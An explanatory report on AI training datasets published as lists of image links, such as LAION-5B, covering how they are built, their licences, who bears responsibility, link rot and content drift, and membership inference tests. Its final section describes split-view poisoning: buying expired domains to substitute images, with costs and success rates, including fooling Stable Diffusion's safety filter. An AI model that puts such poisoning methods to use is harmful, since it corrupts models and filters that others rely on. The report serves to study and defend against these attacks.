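# Accountability for AI training datasets that consist of links to other people's websites

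## How a list of links becomes a trained model

A link dataset is an AI training dataset that its makers publish as a list of web addresses with captions or labels, without the images or videos themselves. Anyone who wants to train a model on it must first download the files from the websites that host them. Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022 that anyone could copy and run, was trained on images from such a list. The people involved mostly never deal with one another. One group compiles the list, another stores it, the owners of millions of websites hold the files, and a company or university trains the model. When a picture turns out to be private, stolen or illegal, each of them controls only part of the process.

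The best-documented example is LAION-5B. The German non-profit LAION (short for Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) released it on 31 March 2022, and with 5.85 billion rows it was the largest public set of images with text. LAION built it because outsiders could not get the collections that big companies used, such as the 400 million pairs of images and captions OpenAI used to train its CLIP model and the 6.6 billion Google used to train BASIC. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to suspected child abuse images among the rows, and LAION has since released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B.

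### From web pages to 5.85 billion rows

LAION's raw material came from Common Crawl, an organisation that has collected web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot about once a month. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) puts a recent snapshot at about 300 tebibytes for some 3 billion pages. A web page's code displays a picture by instructing the browser to fetch the file from a certain address. Many of these instructions include "alt text", a short description that screen readers read to blind users. LAION's software extracted every image instruction with alt text from Common Crawl's files, ran a language detector over the text, and stored the address and text as a candidate pair. The captions are therefore whatever the website's owner typed. One that LAION shows as a random example, which evidently came from a shop, reads "Blue Beach Umbrellas, Point Of Rocks, Crescent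 Beach, Siesta Key - Spiral Notebook".

To download the pictures, LAION used about 300 small rented machines, which took batches of 10,000 addresses and requested the files from the websites. Volunteers also lent their own computers. Beaumont (2022) explains in *LAION-5B*, the announcement on LAION's website, that the addresses were shuffled so that no single website would get too many requests at once. Each batch took 10 to 15 minutes, so 300 machines could work through 12 to 18 million addresses an hour, and through the 50 billion candidates in roughly four to six months. That fits the period LAION gives in the *Appendix (LAION-5B)* to the paper, September 2021 to January 2022.

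The software threw out alt texts of fewer than five characters, pictures under 5 kilobytes, files so large that they might crash a machine, and repeated addresses. Most of the cutting fell to CLIP. CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text, which OpenAI trained together so that a picture and its caption produce similar outputs. Each output is a vector, in the version LAION used a list of 512 numbers. If u is the vector for the picture and v the vector for the alt text, the score for the pair is their cosine similarity:

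s = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. LAION deleted English pairs that scored below 0.28. It scored the remaining pairs with a multilingual version of CLIP and deleted those below 0.26. Its members had chosen these thresholds by looking at test results. This removed about nine in ten candidates and left just under 6 billion.

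The score measures only how well the words fit the picture, so a leaked medical photograph with an accurate caption passes as easily as a picture of an armchair. LAION ran a separate check for illegal content, also using CLIP's vectors, and used another program to estimate how likely each picture was to be sexual. That program flagged about 3 percent of the rows, some 175 million, which LAION kept but tagged so that each user could decide whether to include them. The program was right on 96 percent of a hand-labelled test set, but at this scale that could still mean millions of errors. Schuhmann and colleagues themselves called automated filters "far from perfect". OpenAI also influenced the result without taking part, because LAION used its model to decide which pairs to keep, and nobody outside the company could inspect the data used to train that model.

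LAION then downloaded the remaining pictures again to compute vectors with a larger CLIP model and to estimate which ones had watermarks or sexual content. It kept the 9 terabytes of vectors and used them to build a public search page, where anyone could enter a phrase or a picture and see the closest entries. It did not keep the pictures, but the legality of even the temporary copies was later disputed in court.

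### One row, and the licence on it

LAION published the result as table files. According to Beaumont and Schuhmann and colleagues, a row holds the following:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A 64-bit number |
| URL | The address of the image file |
| TEXT | The alt text from the web page |
| WIDTH, HEIGHT | The size of the picture in pixels |
| LANGUAGE | The detected language, in the multilingual part only |
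| similarity | The CLIP score for picture and text |
| pwatermark | Estimated probability that the picture carries a watermark |
| punsafe | Estimated probability that the picture is unsafe, chiefly sexual |

The rows have no field for the photographer, the people in the picture, the page it appeared on, or the terms under which its owner put it online. Someone who wants to ask permission has only the picture's address to go by.

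LAION released the list under CC-BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse a work, including commercially, as long as they give credit. The licence covers the list itself, which LAION made. "The images are under their copyright," Beaumont wrote. LAION also disclaims copyright in the alt texts, which other people wrote and the list reproduces in full.

On the dataset's page at Hugging Face, the service that stores and distributes it, adamhrv complained in *Suggestion* that the label "CC-BY-4.0" misleads researchers. They say "dataset" and mean the images, but the licence applies only to a list of addresses. Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended the dataset for academic research only, and LAION wrote in the *Appendix (LAION-5B)* that nobody should put models into production on the basis of the uncurated data. The licence contains neither condition, so a company could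 ignore this advice without breaching it.

### Why publish links and not pictures

Size is the most obvious reason to distribute links instead of pictures. The addresses and captions take up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. The pictures took up 240 terabytes, 300 times as much, when LAION's download tool fetched them all. LAION cited size when it declined to archive the files, and it accepted that it cannot guarantee that any picture will still be there when a user tries to download it.

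Copyright gives a list-maker (the person or organisation that compiles and publishes a link dataset) a stronger motive to publish links instead of pictures, because handing out 5.85 billion pictures would mean distributing other people's work. LAION's *FAQ* describes its datasets as "simply indexes to the internet". LAION says that it stores no originals and so has nothing to remove, and that people who want their picture, sound or video taken out should write to whoever hosts the file. It adds that somebody else must have rebuilt any dataset that contains actual pictures.

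LAION makes a similar argument about privacy. It says that a person who finds a picture of themselves through the search page can ask the host to delete it, and that the picture then drops out of the dataset automatically, since the dataset only ever contained the address. Deletion does prevent later downloads from that address, but a trainer who downloaded the picture earlier still has a copy.

LAION also defends openness for its own sake. It argues in the *Appendix (LAION-5B)* that companies with closed collections mostly crawl the web in the same way, and that nobody can look inside theirs. The argument has some force, since Thiel could examine LAION-5B only because LAION had published it. It supports publishing a list that others can search, but it doesn't settle what the list-maker owes the people whose pictures it links to.

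Other list-makers work the same way. Conceptual Captions, which is older than LAION-5B, has versions with 3 million and 12 million pairs. COYO-700M has 747 million pairs. CommonPool, which also comes from Common Crawl, has 12.8 billion, and DataComp-1B is a selection of 1.4 billion of those. Lists for video and sound point to pages on YouTube or Vimeo. Common Crawl itself is different because it stores copies of the text it collects. If a page disappears, someone training a language model can still read its text in the snapshot. Someone training an image model finds only the picture's address there, and can get the picture only if another server still hosts it.

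### From rows to weights

Whoever downloads the files and trains a model on them (the trainer) needs a program that can request billions of addresses without stalling. The common choice is img2dataset, by Romain Beaumont, who also built and ran much of LAION's preparation pipeline. According to *img2dataset* (Beaumont, 2021), the program splits the list into portions of 10,000 rows and gives each portion to a separate process, which opens many connections at once. It waits up to ten seconds for a file and by default does not try again. It shrinks each image to 256 by 256 pixels with white borders, unless the user chooses otherwise, and saves it as a new JPEG file next to its caption. It also records whether each download succeeded and, if not, why. Ten machines processed the 5.8 billion rows of LAION-5B in seven days, at about 9,500 pictures a second.

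A website can object to the use of a picture by sending a signal such as "noai" or "noimageai" along with it. By default, the program img2dataset then leaves that picture out, but a user can switch this off with a single option. The trainer, rather than the list-maker, therefore decides whether to respect the website's wish.

To train a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, software adds random noise to a picture, the model estimates that noise from the noisy picture and its caption, and the software adjusts the model slightly to reduce the error. Stable Diffusion's makers ran this for 237,000 steps on the English part of LAION-5B at low resolution, 194,000 steps on 170 million larger pictures, and 905,000 steps on pictures that a small model on top of CLIP had selected for their looks. Two of these three sources are derived datasets, which LAION made by selecting rows from its own bigger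 list. Other people can also make such selections. One group took 50 million pictures of human faces from LAION-400M, the smaller predecessor of LAION-5B, to train a version of CLIP specialised in faces. The group's stated purpose was not to identify people, but LAION notes that the example shows how users might misuse the data for that.

Training produces the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They fit in a file that anyone can copy and pass on. The trainer can then delete every downloaded picture, and the model will work as before.

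Anyone who has a model's weights can become a fine-tuner by training it further for their own purpose. An early example involved GLIDE, an image generator by OpenAI. OpenAI had removed pictures of people and hate symbols from the public version's training data, so that version could not draw humans. Clay Mullis, a volunteer contributor to LAION, restored this ability by training the model on about 25 million image-caption pairs from LAION-5B. He began on a single consumer graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, then used eight professional processors lent by Stability AI. Mullis filtered his data too, dropping rows with a sexual-content tag and captions that contained certain slurs. But OpenAI's safeguard depended on which pictures it had left out of training, so further training on a different list of pictures undid a large part of it.

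### Who did it?

In *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, Sheh and Geappen (2025) sort those who control training data into creators, hosts, aggregators and users. They point out that the aggregator of a web-scale dataset only links to the hosts, and that hosts and creators may not know their material is included. For a link dataset, the creator is the photographer or other maker of the file, the host is the source site (the website that stores the file), the aggregator is the list-maker and the user is the trainer. The scheme is meant for organisations that want to check their suppliers, so it leaves out the people pictured. LAION did not inform the creators, the hosts or the people pictured. It inferred website owners' consent from their robots.txt files, which list the parts of a site that crawlers should avoid, and conceded that the people in the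 photographs might never have agreed to the upload.

Two other parties are the fine-tuner and the platform. A platform, such as Hugging Face, stores and distributes lists and weights that others upload. One organisation can fill several roles. Hugging Face hosts LAION-5B and helped pay for it, as did Stability AI, which released Stable Diffusion.

The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute in so many ways to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. In a later chapter, *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he holds a person responsible for an outcome if that person's acts or omissions helped to cause it and did not happen in ignorance or under compulsion. Both conditions allow excuses, but he rejects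 several, including "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." A list-maker could easily say this, since the picture was public and other crawlers would have found it. Thompson answers that if the excuse holds for one party, it holds for all the others, and then nobody is responsible.

He has less to offer on a second difficulty, that the people who knew of a defect may not have been the ones with the power to fix it. He proposes appointing overseers with a defined duty to watch over the structure and correct it. Someone inside a ministry or an oil company can make that appointment. But the photographer's website, LAION, Hugging Face and a model trainer on another continent have no common superior, so only a law or a contract could put an overseer over all of them.

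Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, see the same split at a later stage. Developers know a model's weak points but not how it will be used, and users know their own use but not those weak points. Reed and colleagues argue that regulation assumes one party has both knowledge and control. Making a single party fully responsible would leave it liable for things it could neither know nor prevent, so they would divide responsibility by contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, allow a different approach. Society may designate a party as accountable even if it did not directly cause the harm, because it has the money or can explain what happened. The disagreement matters for link datasets because the parties nearest to the harm may be unpaid volunteers,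 while those with money may be only indirectly involved.

### Four questions for each party

LAION knew in general what its list contained. It wrote in the *Appendix (LAION-5B)* that the list included sexually explicit, racist and abusive items and might include confidential data. It did not know every row that led to such material. By Thompson's standard, general knowledge is enough to rule out ignorance as an excuse, because it is enough that a person should have expected mistakes of the sort that occurred. The law, however, often requires knowledge of the specific items.

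Each party can act only on what it holds. The source site can delete the original file, the list-maker can delete the row containing the link, the platform hosting the list can delete its copy, and the trainer can delete the picture it downloaded. Someone who fine-tunes the trained model may have only its weights, and so no picture to delete.

An actor that can delete data does not necessarily have a duty to do so. Cooper and colleagues, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, call an actor accountable when it has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify itself to a forum that can question it and perhaps impose sanctions. The forum may be a court or a regulator, and the people harmed have a claim to be part of it. LAION's form for requesting the deletion of rows with personal data responds to such an obligation under European data protection law, but its advice to use the data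 only for research does not.

A remedy can mean stopping a harm or compensating for it. LAION can delete a photograph's row from its list, but the file stays online and any model already trained on it stays as it is. Compensation takes money, and one argument Thompson reports for holding organisations responsible is that they usually have more of it than individuals do. But unpaid developers put LAION's list together with computing power from sponsors, so it is not obvious who would pay.

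## Dead links and changed images

When a list-maker compiles a link dataset, its software records what each address returns that day. By the time a trainer visits the same addresses months or years later, some no longer return the file, which is called link rot, and others return a different one, which is called content drift. Trainers notice link rot because the download fails, but they can easily miss content drift because the download succeeds and the list still supplies the old caption for the new picture.

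### How a link fails

A program that fetches a picture first looks up which server the domain name in the address points to. Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, the lookup eventually finds nothing. If the lookup finds a server, the program requests the file. A server that no longer has the file normally returns error 404, "not found". A server can also have the file but refuse to send it, with error 403, "forbidden", often because its software has detected an automated visitor. Slow servers and expired security certificates also cause failures.

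*A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports why some downloads of pictures from DataComp, the project behind CommonPool and DataComp-1B, failed. By 3 April 2026 the downloading program had tried 371.8 million links and received a file from 76.1 percent of them. Of all attempts, 6.5 percent ended in refusals, 6.4 percent in missing files, 2.9 percent in unknown domain names and the remaining 8 percent in various other faults.

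Refusal was therefore the most common reason for a failed download, slightly ahead of deletion. A picture whose download was refused may still load in a browser, and a second trainer with a slower program might receive it too. The same link can therefore fail for one trainer and work for another on the same day.

Some servers send an error page but report success, so a program that saves whatever arrives will store web pages under image filenames. Giano, Severini and colleagues (2026), in *Theia*, had to guard against this when they rebuilt part of Incidents1M, a collection of disaster photographs that its makers publish as links with labels. Trying to open each file as an image exposes the error. A placeholder graphic with the words "image not available" still opens normally, and the trainer then pairs it with the caption of the lost photograph.

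### How a picture changes while its link still works

A website owner who redesigns a site may shrink its pictures, compress them again or convert them to a newer format. Viewers see the same picture, but the file is different. The owner can also put a new picture at the old address, as a shop might when it keeps one file name for its current offer. The data a user downloads can therefore differ from what the list-maker saw, as Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*. They also note that an image address often belongs to a cloud provider or a content delivery network, a company that delivers files for many websites. The list does not record the page that displayed the picture, so if the file moves, a trainer has no page to check for its new address.

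A link can also return a different image after its domain changes owner. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that a speculator had bought a domain in one list, and every image request to it now returned an advertisement. Somebody could buy a domain and replace its images to influence a model, but images usually change for more ordinary reasons.

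### Conceptual Captions, 2018 to 2023

Measuring drift requires the original files, which most list-makers do not keep. Carlini and colleagues had obtained the files from the first download of the smaller version of Conceptual Captions in 2018. In 2023 they downloaded from the same addresses again and compared the cryptographic hash of each old file with that of the new one. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if any part of the file changes.

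Of 3.3 million pictures in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and 1.1 million of those had the same hash as before. The other 1.8 million had changed. The share of links that survived is

2.9 / 3.3 ≈ 0.879

or 88 percent. If the same fraction r of the remaining links dies every year, then after five years

(1 − r)⁵ = 0.879, so r = 1 − 0.879^(1/5) ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5 percent a year. The unchanged files are 1.1 / 2.9 ≈ 38 percent of those still online and 1.1 / 3.3 ≈ 33 percent of the original set. Applying the same formula to the 33 percent gives

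1 − 0.333^(1/5) ≈ 0.20

so the list lost about a fifth of its remaining original files each year. At these rates half of the links would be dead after about 27 years, but half of the original files would be gone or altered after little more than three. Drift cost the list 1.8 million original files, against 0.4 million for link rot.

Two measurements five years apart cannot show whether links are lost at a steady rate, and on the web in general they do not seem to be. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* describes a study of 27.3 million addresses from 1996 to 2021. About 65 percent were dead by 2023, and most of those had stopped working within their first few years. The same article cites the Pew Research Center's finding that 38 percent of web pages from 2013 were inaccessible a decade later, an average loss of nearly 5 percent of the remaining pages each year. Both studies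 looked mostly at pages, so they offer only a rough comparison for image files.

The count of 1.8 million changed files is an upper limit on the pictures that now look different, because it includes files that websites merely resized or recompressed. Carlini and colleagues did not say how many of those there were. They found two domains that appeared to have changed hands but still had the same owners, with re-encoded pictures. A re-encoded picture is as good as the original for a trainer who shrinks every picture to 256 pixels. The share of surviving links that return a visibly different picture could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to 62 percent.

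### LAION-400M after five and nine months

Carlini and colleagues used a less strict measure on LAION-400M, which has about 408 million rows. Nobody had saved the original files, but LAION had published a CLIP vector for each picture when it released the dataset in November 2021. The researchers downloaded the pictures again in April and August 2022, computed new vectors and counted a picture as changed if the cosine similarity between its old and new vectors was below 0.99. They found 175 million changed pictures in April (about 43 percent of the list) and 183 million in August (about 45 percent). Of the list's 5.6 million domains, 4.1 million held at least one changed picture in April and 4.2 million in August.

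This measure also counts harmless changes. Two encodings of one photograph give similar vectors, but a different size or heavier compression can push their similarity below the strict 0.99 limit. The timing also suggests harmless changes. The count reached 175 million within five months and then grew by only 8 million in the next four. If owners had been replacing pictures at a steady pace, it should have kept climbing. The pattern looks more like a one-time difference between LAION's copies and the later downloads, for example because servers sent another size or format. Some changed pictures may also have gone offline between April and August and dropped out of the count.

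Carlini and colleagues inspected a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found none that looked malicious. Many still belonged to their original owners, and others were up for sale.

Linked documents also change or disappear. *RefinedGAW* (2026) presents a text dataset of German academic documents, part of which users must download again from the original addresses. In a test on 3 August 2026, 56 percent of the PDF files that the researchers could download were byte-for-byte identical to the archived ones. These unchanged files came from 23 percent of all the PDF addresses in the sample, which implies that only about 41 percent of the addresses still returned a file. The unchanged share among surviving files is higher than the 38 percent for Conceptual Captions, perhaps because websites rarely re-encode PDFs.

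### How much trainers can still download

In *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models*, Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2023) found that about 10 percent of the LAION-5B links they tried were dead when the dataset was about a year old. For *Unmasking LAION-5B*, a study of the faces in the data, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) drew about a million links from Re-LAION-5B, which dates from 2024, and could retrieve only 46 percent of the pictures. Lee and colleagues, who studied two samples of CommonPool for signs of owners' consent, could still download about 77 percent of each.

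| List | Reported by | Links tried | Pictures retrieved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool, small sample | Lee and colleagues | 12.8 million | 9.8 million | 77% |
| CommonPool, medium sample | Lee and colleagues | 128.0 million | 98.3 million | 77% |
| DataComp | Oh and colleagues | 371.8 million | 282.9 million | 76% |
| Re-LAION-5B, English | Dominguez-Catena and colleagues | 501,147 | 227,748 | 45% |
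| Re-LAION-5B, multilingual | Dominguez-Catena and colleagues | 503,130 | 236,413 | 47% |

The CommonPool figure is easy to interpret because every picture in that list had already downloaded once. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports that CommonPool's makers fetched 16.8 billion pictures, filtered them down to 12.8 billion and released the addresses in April 2023. A quarter of those addresses failed in tests published two and a half years later, a loss of roughly 10 percent a year and about four times the rate for Conceptual Captions. Part of the difference may come from the faster early decay of links, and part from websites blocking automated visitors, since the paper reports that many sites have tightened their rules against AI scraping since 2023.

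The Re-LAION figure of 46 percent is much lower than DataComp's 76 percent, although the two lists overlap substantially. LAION's list is older, but only by about a year. A likelier explanation is that Dominguez-Catena and colleagues checked the hash of each picture against the one in LAION's data. If they dropped files that no longer matched, their figure excludes changed pictures as well as dead links. If LAION's links also survive about as often as DataComp's, roughly 60 percent of the live files would be unchanged (0.46 / 0.76 ≈ 0.6), which is plausible next to the 38 percent in Conceptual Captions after five years. This explanation is a guess, but it shows why a download rate means little without knowing what counted as a successful download.

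Oh and colleagues' size rule matters even more. They kept only images whose shorter side was at least 256 pixels, which excluded 34.9 percent of all the links they tried, more than all failed downloads combined. They got usable images from 39.6 percent of the links, but this figure doesn't measure link rot because the size limit caused most of the loss.

### Filling the gaps with other pictures

Recent projects often need a fixed number of images and take new ones from the list until they have it. Giano and colleagues wanted 100,000 from Incidents1M. Their program tried each link several times with growing pauses and, if every attempt failed, replaced it with one of about 1.7 million further links. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, sampled Re-LAION at random until they had 10,000 working links, because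 a large portion of its links no longer worked.

Replacing dead links keeps the number of pictures constant but changes which pictures are in the collection. Someone who runs Giano and colleagues' program next year will again get 100,000 photographs of disasters, but not the same ones. The replacements also come only from what is still online. If small personal websites disappear faster than big photo platforms, each round of replacement shifts the collection further towards the platforms.

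Web archives could sometimes supply the original instead. In the Pew sample, 26 percent of the addresses were dead, and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, a public store of old copies of web pages and files, had copies for about 60 percent of those. The share was lower for pictures. Hong and colleagues found Wayback Machine records for 21.3 percent of a sample of failed CommonPool links. An archived copy may also bring back a picture that its owner deleted on purpose, even though the dead link benefited the person in it.

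### Two trainers with one list

Two companies that both say they trained on CommonPool have trained on partly different pictures, because each downloaded its own copies. A trainer who downloaded Conceptual Captions in 2018 and one who downloaded it in 2023 would have had only 1.1 million identical files in common. The files in a single download are also collected at different times. Carlini and colleagues, who bought lapsed domains and logged the requests to them, saw that some users downloaded the 12-million-image version of Conceptual Captions in a few hours, while others took several weeks.

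Download settings add to the differences. CommonPool's download program blurs faces by default, but users can turn that off. One trainer may leave out small pictures and another may keep them. Oh and colleagues had an AI model write new captions for the pictures they received, then published the captions without the pictures. Anyone who later combines those captions with fresh downloads may pair a description from 2026 with a different picture.

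The original trainer can avoid the problem by keeping the files, or at least a record of which addresses worked and the hash of what they returned. An outsider cannot recreate that record afterwards, which weakens audits of existing models. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found that men, White people and adults aged 20 to 39 were over-represented among 79,902 faces in their Re-LAION pictures. They put the margin of error at about half a percentage point for the smaller of their two samples. That margin covers sampling error among the pictures they could retrieve, but not the 54 percent they could not, whose faces may differ in ways nobody can now check. Their results describe what a trainer would get from the list today, and are weaker evidence about what Stable Diffusion learned from in 2022.

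Outsiders often don't know which list of links was used to train a newer model. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), developers have become cautious about disclosing their training data, so it is hard to tell how much current image generators still rely on LAION.

### Proving that a picture was included

A person who suspects that a model learned from their photograph can first look for its address in the list. LAION's public search page once made this easy, but Hong and colleagues found it offline in 2025. Its code is still available to anyone able to run it on their own machine. A match shows that the list-maker's software found the picture, but not whether the trainer selected that row, whether the address worked on the day of the download, or whether it returned the same photograph. The trainer's download records could show this, but the trainer may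 have deleted them or decline to share them.

The remaining evidence is the model itself. A membership inference attack uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether a particular example was in its training data. For a diffusion model, the tester adds noise to the photograph, as in training, and measures the model's error in estimating that noise. An unusually small error suggests that the model was trained on the photograph.

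Dubiński and colleagues tested how well this works on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using a dataset they built called LAION-mi. They took "members" from the part of LAION's list that the model had trained on, and "non-members" from the multilingual part, which it had not trained on. Because images are often copied across the web, they discarded about three quarters of the candidate non-members as possible duplicates of training images. They also selected members whose captions resembled those of the non-members, since otherwise a test could succeed by recognising the style of the captions.

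Each test was set to wrongly identify 1 percent of the non-members, the images outside the training data, as members. Random guessing would then catch 1 percent of the members, and the best test caught 2.51 percent. A person whose photograph really was in the training data would have about one chance in forty of showing it with that test. A positive result is also weak evidence, because it is only about 2.5 times as likely for a member as for a non-member. Someone who began with even odds would move to about 72 percent. This test also needs the model's weights. The test for a commercial service that returns only finished pictures caught 0.35 percent of the members, which is worse than guessing.

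Link rot and drift also affect the measurement. Dubiński and colleagues acknowledged that they could not be certain every "member" had been in the training set, since they could not control what an address had returned when Stability AI's model was in training. This probably matters little for the conclusion. If a tenth of the supposed members had never been in the training data and triggered the test 1 percent of the time, as non-members do, the rate for actual members, x, would satisfy 0.9x + 0.1 × 1 = 2.51, so x would be about 2.7 percent. Even if half had never been in the data, the rate would be only about 4 percent.

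The same kind of test can work very well on a fine-tuned model. When the researchers trained Stable Diffusion further on 633 pictures of Pokémon, their best test identified 99.5 percent of them at the same false-alarm rate. They consider this result a misleading guide to large models, because a model trained on so few pictures starts to memorise them. But it is the more relevant result for an artist whose work is in a small fine-tuning set.

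A stronger method for large models is possible in theory. The tester trains several dozen imitations of the model, each on a known part of the data, and compares their results on the disputed picture. Dubiński and colleagues estimate that training Stable Diffusion once costs about $600,000, so the imitations would cost well over $10 million. The tester would also need the original training pictures, many of which are no longer at their linked addresses.

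## Expired domains, substituted images and the checks against them

When a website owner stops paying for a domain name, someone else can register it and control what every address under it returns. Suppose a shop selling beach umbrellas closes and its domain lapses. A link dataset made while the shop was open still lists the addresses of its images, each with a caption such as "blue umbrella". The captions stay the same because they are stored in the dataset, but the images can change because a trainer's program downloads whatever the new owner's server returns.

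Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could influence a model by replacing images at the listed addresses before the trainer downloads them. This is a form of poisoning, which means tampering with training data so that the resulting model makes mistakes the attacker wants. They called it split-view poisoning because the list-maker and the trainer see different pictures at the same address.

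The attacker in this scenario has little money, ordinary skills and no inside contacts, and works only from the published list. The attacker cannot edit captions or add rows, and everyone else involved is assumed to act honestly. The attack works as long as trainers don't compare the files they download with the ones the list-maker saw. The attacker doesn't need to know when a trainer will download the files, because everyone who does so after the attacker buys the domain gets the new ones. Trainers who downloaded earlier are safe.

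Criminals already buy lapsed domains to steal data or spread malware, including those of closed banks and of sites that supplied code to other websites. Abandoned social media accounts can also change hands, as Sheh and Geappen point out, so a picture may be at risk even if the platform hosting it keeps its domain.

### How much of each list was for sale

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten link datasets from two data centres, in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They then checked whether a registrar, a company that rents out domain names, was offering it, and left out names that speculators already held. Their results, with the oldest list at the top, were these:

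| List | Released | Pictures (millions) | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 (at least) | Hashes of the image files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | Yes, since version 1.2 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | Yes |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | No |
| Conceptual Captions, small | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | Added after the study |
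| Conceptual Captions, large | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | Added after the study |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | Added after the study |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | Perceptual only |
| LAION-5B, English | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | Added after the study |
| LAION-5B, multilingual | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | Added after the study |
| LAION-5B, no language | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | Added after the study |

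The 0.71 percent for LAION-400M comes to about 2.9 million pictures. PubFig's share is much higher but comes to only about 3,900 pictures. However, PubFig, FaceScrub and VGG Face are collections of faces labeled with people's names, so whoever takes over a domain they link to can put any face under the names attached to its pictures.

Older lists generally have more expired domains, but a new list can have some on the day it is released. When COYO-700M came out on 30 August 2022, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1 percent of its images that day for less than $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting links, and some of the domains they visited early on had expired by the time they published.

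The study's smallest and most quoted estimate is that, at July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 percent of every list for less than $60 a year by registering expired domains. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. Because domains are rented by the year, the attacker would have to keep paying until someone downloaded the images to train a model.

### Who was still downloading

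Substituted images do harm only if someone still downloads the images on the list. To check whether anyone did, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests to them for a year, starting in August 2022. About 15 million requests arrived each month, many of them from search engines and other crawlers unrelated to the datasets. The researchers therefore counted a visitor as training a model on a dataset only if it had requested at least 90 percent of that dataset's images on their domains, including at least one from each of the six, and if at least half of its requests were for that dataset. For the small version of Conceptual Captions, these criteria reduced the count from 2,401 visitors to 64.

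Even with this strict rule, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have tampered with. Their own server returned a "not found" error for every image request. A notice on each domain offered to return it to its former owner if it had lapsed by accident, but nobody got in touch.

Few people downloaded the billion-row lists in full. Most took subsets such as LAION-Aesthetics, which consists almost entirely of rows from the English part of LAION-5B. A substituted image can therefore reach trainers through a derived dataset even if they never opened the original list.

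### What substituted pictures do to a model

Earlier experiments had let the attacker write the captions and had used about three million pictures. Carlini and colleagues tested whether poisoning would still work without control of the captions, on a list more than a hundred times as long. They replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, all from domains that someone could have bought for $1,000 in total, and trained a CLIP model on that copy. Their attempts to make the model put a chosen picture in the wrong category succeeded 60 percent of the time. Attempts to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter, which relies on CLIP, classify a chosen picture as unsafe succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

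A thousand pictures are 0.00025 percent of the list, a fortieth of what $60 would buy. This comparison somewhat overstates how easy the attack is, because the experiment needed pictures whose existing captions suited its purpose, and the cheapest domains may not have them. The team also didn't train an image generator. But people use CLIP models to select entries for new lists and to filter pictures, so a poisoned model's errors could spread well beyond the model itself.

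A longer list dilutes the poison only if the share of poisoned pictures matters, rather than their number. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), a study of CLIP-type models, supports the number. Success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned samples and then levelled off, in one experiment at 35 poisoned samples for each targeted picture. But the attacks in that study altered captions, which the buyer of a domain can't do. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, which deals with language models, gives evidence for the share, since 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Both mixtures were 40 percent poison, far above the share on any web-scale list.

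The dispute matters less than it might seem for link datasets. If the share of the dataset is what counts, an attacker who needed 1,000 pictures in LAION-400M would need about 5,700 in the English part of LAION-5B, but $1,000 would have bought at least 230,000.

Image generators are vulnerable too. In *Silent Branding Attack* (2025), researchers altered pictures so that a generator trained on them adds a particular logo to its output even when the user doesn't ask for one. To support their claim that a trainer wouldn't notice, they asked people to accept or reject each altered picture as if choosing training material. A trainer with millions of pictures will look at very few of them anyway.

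### Has anyone done it?

Carlini's team searched for domains that had new owners and returned different pictures. In the small version of Conceptual Captions they found the speculator who returned advertisements, and in LAION-400M they found nobody. The search covered only two of the ten lists, and for Conceptual Captions it left out domains with ten pictures or fewer. It would also have missed an attacker who broke into a working website, because the domain's owner would not have changed. Most of the search took place before the study made the method widely known.

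Some later sources suggest that the attack has since happened. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that New Zealand's cyber security agency issued in March 2026 with agencies from seven other countries, states that attackers are already poisoning AI training data. It cites joint reporting on AI data security, which appears to be NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency and other agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. That guide calls split-view poisoning a viable threat and names LAION-2B and COYO-700M as vulnerable, but it takes its figures from the 2023 study and treats the attack as something people could do.

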